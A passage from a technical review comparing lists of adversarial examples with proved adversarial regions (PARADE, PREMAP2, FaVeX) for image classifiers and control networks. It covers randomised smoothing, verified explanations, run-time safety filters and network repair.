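With three or four parameters, sampling takes little compute, so one alternative to a proof is to test random points in a box and accept the box if nearly all of them are adversarial. Dimitrov and colleagues tested how reliable such boxes are. They used the digit classifier with 48,064 neurons and let pictures rotate by up to 10 degrees, grow or shrink by up to 15% and shear by up to 3%. They adapted a 2018 method by Athalye and colleagues to search for large boxes in which at least 90% of random samples were adversarial.

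The search produced 24 boxes, with an average score of 95.5%. Dimitrov and colleagues then scored a smaller box, with sides one tenth as long, at the corner of each box nearest to the unaltered picture. Of these 24 smaller boxes, 14 scored below 50%, and nine of those scored zero.

With three parameters, such a corner fills 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the box. If every point in it is harmless, the overall score drops by only 0.1 percentage points, and a sample of 100 points has a 90% chance of missing the corner. A box that scores 95.5% could contain 45 harmless regions of this size.

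The harmless points are likely to collect on the side of the box nearest the original picture, because the boundary of the adversarial set runs between the box and that picture. In the running example, about 95% of the box x₁ ≥ 0.45 is adversarial, but the figure is only 9% in a box one tenth as wide and one tenth as high, placed against the middle of its left edge. The near side also contains the smallest changes to the picture, so the overall score overstates the attack's strength.

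The comparison slightly understates what sampling can do. A directed search inside the box, like the one used to check a finished region, would probably find most of these corners without any proof. Dimitrov and colleagues found them by sampling in the right place. Still, only a proof can rule out non-adversarial inputs elsewhere in the box.

Even with a proof required, PARADE produced a region in most attempts. For the same rotations, scalings and shears, it succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts, taking about 14 minutes on each. Over nine combinations of such changes on three networks, it succeeded in 356 of 392. A simpler method, which cut the starting box into equal parts and tried to prove each one, succeeded 33 times and usually took at least as long.

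For rotation, scaling and shear, the regions give some tolerance, because PARADE maximises the logarithm of the volume, which leaves every parameter some range. Any combination of angle, scaling and shear within the stated limits is certain to produce the wrong label. For changes to individual pixels, the tolerance can be zero, because PARADE's linear program often fixes some pixels at a single value that no camera will reproduce exactly.

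### Attacks that survive noise

Randomised smoothing is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. Each copy has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. If at least a share p of the noisy copies gets one label, with p above ½, the smoothed classifier provably keeps that label within a Euclidean distance of

σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A share of 84% gives a radius of about σ, and 97.7% gives about 2σ.

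The guarantee applies to wrong labels as well as right ones, so the radius around an adversarial picture measures how firmly the attack has fooled the defence. Dimitrov and colleagues trained five networks on noisy pictures and built a PARADE box for each attackable picture. They took the centre of each box, moved it back within the permitted distance of the original picture where necessary, and compared its strength with that of the individual attacks. The table gives average strengths relative to that of the box's centre, which is set to 1.

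| Network | Centre of a uniformly shrunk box | Average attack | Attack at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The centres are two to six times as strong as the average attack, but only 1.6 to 2.7 times as strong as the attack at the 95th percentile. The second comparison is fairer, because someone with a list of attacks would pick a strong one. The noise level also favours PARADE. Dimitrov and colleagues chose the σ that maximised their own method's strength, then used it for all the others because tuning it for every attack would have taken too much computation.

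The proof contributes little to this result. Gaussian noise changes every pixel, so if the box fixes even one pixel, every noisy copy of the centre lies outside the proved region. Dimitrov and colleagues suspect that the centres do well because adversarial examples are unusually dense around them. The centres of the uniformly shrunk boxes also beat the average attack on all five networks, which supports this explanation.

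The centre of a region is still a single point, so one could look for a similar point without proving anything, for instance by averaging the attacks on the list or by attacking the smoothed classifier directly, as Salman and colleagues did in 2019. The experiment includes neither method, so it shows that region centres are good attacks, but not that one needs a region to find such attacks.

### Explaining an error

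A box also gives a range for each pixel, and Dimitrov and colleagues read these ranges as an explanation. Their example is a region of 10²⁸⁴ variations on a picture of a 5, all of which the large digit classifier classifies as a 3. Most pixels near the edge of the picture can vary a lot, while those close to the digit have a mix of wide and narrow ranges. The pixels with the widest ranges are all part of the digit. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the error is sensitive to the pixels with narrow ranges.

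A wide range proves that the pixel can take any value in it and the network will still make the error, as long as every other pixel stays within its own range. The narrow ranges are much harder to interpret, because they depend on what the linear program maximises as well as on the network.

If two pixels each range from 0 to 1 and the margin is x₁ + 1.01x₂ − 1, the pixels matter almost equally. But to maximise the total width, the linear program restricts the pixel with the larger coefficient, so x₂ must lie between 0.99 and 1 while x₁ keeps its full range. A reader would conclude from the widths that the error depends on x₂ and hardly at all on x₁, and would conclude the opposite if the coefficients were swapped.

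De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) use a more direct method in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. Their tool, FaVeX, takes one pixel at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the label can change when that pixel and all the pixels already marked "invariant" may each vary by up to ε. If the verifier proves that the label stays the same, the new pixel is also marked "invariant". If the verifier finds an input with a different label, the pixel is marked "counterfactual" and keeps its original value in later checks. If the verifier runs out of time, the pixel is marked "unknown".

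Earlier definitions grouped unknown pixels with counterfactual ones and held both fixed. De Palma and colleagues let the unknown pixels vary, which makes it easier to find inputs that change the label. On a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units, the analysis took four hours per picture under the older definition and found no such inputs. Under the new definition, it took 74 minutes and sorted the 784 pixels into 207 counterfactual, 249 unknown and about 328 invariant ones. These figures are averages over only three pictures.

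The result still depends on the order in which the tool visits the pixels and on how it treats unknowns. In a nine-feature example from De Palma and colleagues, one feature is invariant under the old definition and counterfactual under the new one. Their explanations also concern the label of an unaltered picture, not an error. But the same procedure could start from an adversarial example, and the invariant pixels would then form a proved adversarial box in which each pixel either varies over its full range or stays fixed. Sorting pixels into three groups would at least separate those that matter from those where the proof failed, which PARADE's widths do not.

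Björklund and colleagues explain predictions with shares instead of ranges. A common way to test whether part of a picture matters is to cover it and see whether the label changes, but the result depends on what covers it. PREMAP2 estimates the share of all possible fillings of a small patch that leave the label unchanged, and a low share means the patch is important.

To check this, Björklund and colleagues joined a traffic sign and three unrelated photographs into one picture and trained a classifier to recognise the sign. The pixels that matter must then lie in the quadrant with the sign. On 20 new pictures, every pixel they picked out using the shares was in that quadrant. For about a fifth of the explanations, though, no patch they tried changed the label, so the shares gave no ranking. They then ranked the patches by how long PREMAP2 took to describe them, assuming that the network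 is more nonlinear where PREMAP2 takes longer. With this addition, the results came close to those of SHAP, the best of three standard explanation methods they tested. SHAP takes a few seconds at most, while PREMAP2 can take ten minutes on a single patch.

The shares in this test come from sampling the network, not from the polyhedra, so a list of random fillings with their labels would give the same ranking. The polyhedra contribute only the running time that breaks the ties.

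### How much of the ball is unsafe

A list of successful attacks doesn't show what share of the ball is adversarial, because attacks search for errors. A thousand successes may all come from one small part of the ball. Random inputs don't have this bias, so they can be used to estimate the share. With 2,000 samples, Björklund and colleagues got 90% confidence intervals less than 1% wide for most of their tasks. If none of 2,000 random inputs is adversarial, the adversarial share is below 0.15% with 95% confidence.

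A proved region adds a minimum share of nearby inputs that are adversarial, and this minimum does not depend on chance. It is useful when the region is large, as it can be when the input is a few sensor readings, or when someone will dispute the figure. For images, the minimum is so close to zero that it is hardly more informative than one adversarial example.

A share of volume treats all inputs in the ball as equally likely, so it is also not a probability of failure. PREMAP2 can give each sampled input a weight. In one test, Björklund and colleagues gave less weight to patches with pixels brighter than anything else in a dark photograph, because a real sticker photographed in the same light would rarely look like that. The weights change how much each input counts towards the coverage but don't affect the proof that every input in the polyhedra has the required label.

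### Monitoring inputs while the network runs

Dimitrov and colleagues suggested, but did not try, storing regions and flagging any incoming picture that falls inside one, in the earlier version of the PARADE paper from 2020. The test takes only a single matrix-vector product, and it never raises a false alarm if the proof is correct and the true label is constant in the ball.

A region that fills a tiny part of the ball will catch very few attacks, and an attacker who knows the region can avoid it. A simpler monitor catches more. Whoever stores a region must know which original picture it belongs to and what the correct label is. The simpler monitor checks whether an input is within ε of that picture and whether the label the network already computes is t. By definition, the inputs that meet both conditions are the adversarial inputs for t in the ball, so this monitor catches all of them,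 inside the region or not. Neither monitor helps with a picture that is not close to any stored one, which is the usual situation for a deployed classifier.

Björklund and colleagues give an example closer to a working monitor. It uses a two-input network that Kotha and colleagues had trained to recognise outliers, meaning inputs unlike its training data. An outer description of the accepted inputs had already made it possible to certify points outside it as outliers. PREMAP2 adds an inner description, so points inside that can be certified as accepted. The inner description took 6.9 seconds to compute and the outer one 2.9. But certification here only establishes how the network classifies a point, and for a single point, running the network once gives the same result. The descriptions are more useful before deployment, when a designer wants to see everything the network will accept.

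For control systems, a safe region is more natural to check at run time. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* describes a filter for a model racing car. Before each steering command, the filter predicts the next state and uses a verified network to check whether that state is in the set from which the car can stay safe. If not, a simple backup controller takes over. In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the normal controller crashed every time and the backup controller crashed four times. With the filter, the car never crashed, although the filter intervened in 58% of the steps on average. The unsafe regions were used earlier to train the network, but the filter uses no list of them while the car is driving.

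### Retraining and repairing a network

The training procedure in that work corrects the network on states it wrongly marks as safe. The table compares two ways of finding these states, gradient attacks and sampling from boxes of likely errors. Both versions finish with the same exact verifier. "Coverage" is the share of truly safe states that the finished certificate includes. The times are for the whole procedure.

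| Task | Inputs | Coverage, attacks | Coverage, regions | Time, attacks | Time, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 9,000 s | 1,729 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The largest gains are on the robot arm and on the racing car, where training on attacks produced no certificate within the time limit. For the cart and pole, regions saved time but did not enlarge the certificate. The set of errors there has curved edges, and boxes fit it so loosely that many of the sampled states were useless for training. The averages come from only three random starts. For the unicycle and the robot arm, the standard deviation of the attack-based time is larger than the average, so a single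 slow run may account for much of the difference.

A second experiment replaced the boxes with random samples from the whole state space. On the pendulum, training took 1,934 steps on average with random sampling and 1,563 with the boxes. On the robot arm, random sampling produced no verified certificate in 5,000 steps, while the boxes produced one after about 2,100. So it helps to know where the errors are. On the pendulum, the boxes also still outperformed attacks when the network was twice as wide, needing 496 steps instead of 965.

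The network still trains on points, however. The boxes are unproved and are used to produce a better list of points, spread over more of the set of errors. Attacks from many widely spaced starting points might have some of the same effect, and the experiments do not rule that out. Dimitrov and colleagues also suggest using their proved image regions for training, but they did not test it.

Sotoudeh and Thakur showed in 2019 that network repair can use the whole region. They aim to change a few weights so that the network behaves correctly throughout a polytope. Gradient training works on finitely many points, so it cannot guarantee this. But if the scores are linear on the polytope, each margin takes its lowest value at a corner, so a repair that works at all the corners works throughout the polytope.

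The running example shows why a list is not enough for this. Suppose we can change only the two output weights, so that the score of t is w₁·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + w₂·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both weights are now 1. Setting w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0 corrects the adversarial example (1, 0), because t's score falls from 2 to 0.9, below o's score of 1. At (1, 1), however, t still scores 1.8. The trapezoid around (1, 0) from the exact description has the corners (½, ½), (½, −½), (1, 1) and (1, −1), where t scores w₁, w₂, 2w₁ and 2w₂. If both weights are below ½, all four scores are below 1, and the network classifies the entire trapezoid correctly. In this example, the same change also corrects the two triangles.

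Changing weights in earlier layers is harder because it also moves the boundaries between the linear pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore convert the network into an equivalent form, a Masking Network, in which the pieces stay fixed when the weights change. They look for weights that satisfy as many corner conditions as possible. A general-purpose solver was too slow, so they change one weight at a time, using an efficient algorithm that solves the single-weight problem exactly.

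In three attempts to repair the aircraft network that sometimes advises a turn towards the intruder, making a small number of changes was effective, and repairs made on one two-dimensional slice of the input space could also improve the behaviour on others. But the method depends on the region having few corners. A box with 784 free pixels has about 10²³⁶ corners, so this form of repair is for slices and small controllers, not whole images.

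### When the list is better

A list takes less computation than a region. PARADE begins by collecting 5,000 attacks per case, so anyone who wants a region for an image classifier must first build a list and then compute the proof as well. The proof adds nothing if the aim is only to show that a network can fail, or to collect failures for someone to look at.

Attacks also work on networks that are far too large for a verifier. Dimitrov and colleagues name this limit on size as the main obstacle to practical use of their method, and new verification techniques are often first tested on small networks. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests its technique on networks for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. An attack also returns an actual input, which one can run on the deployed system, rounding included, to see the wrong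 label, whereas the proof for a region usually concerns an idealised network.

The other strength of a list is variety. Dimitrov and colleagues note that the adversarial set usually consists of many separate parts. A polyhedron is convex, so it must lie within one of them, and they think building a region for every part would take too much computation on a realistic network. A list can include examples from dozens of parts. An engineer who wants to know how many different ways a classifier fails would probably learn more from a hundred scattered examples than from a region containing 10⁵⁷³ similar images.

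It therefore makes sense to start with a list and build a region only to support a claim about *every* input in some set. Such a claim might be that a rotated picture fools the network at every angle in a range, that a repair leaves no errors in a polytope, or that at least a certain share of the ball is adversarial. If a rare exception would do no harm, a region checked by sampling is enough, provided someone has also used an attack to search it for exceptions.
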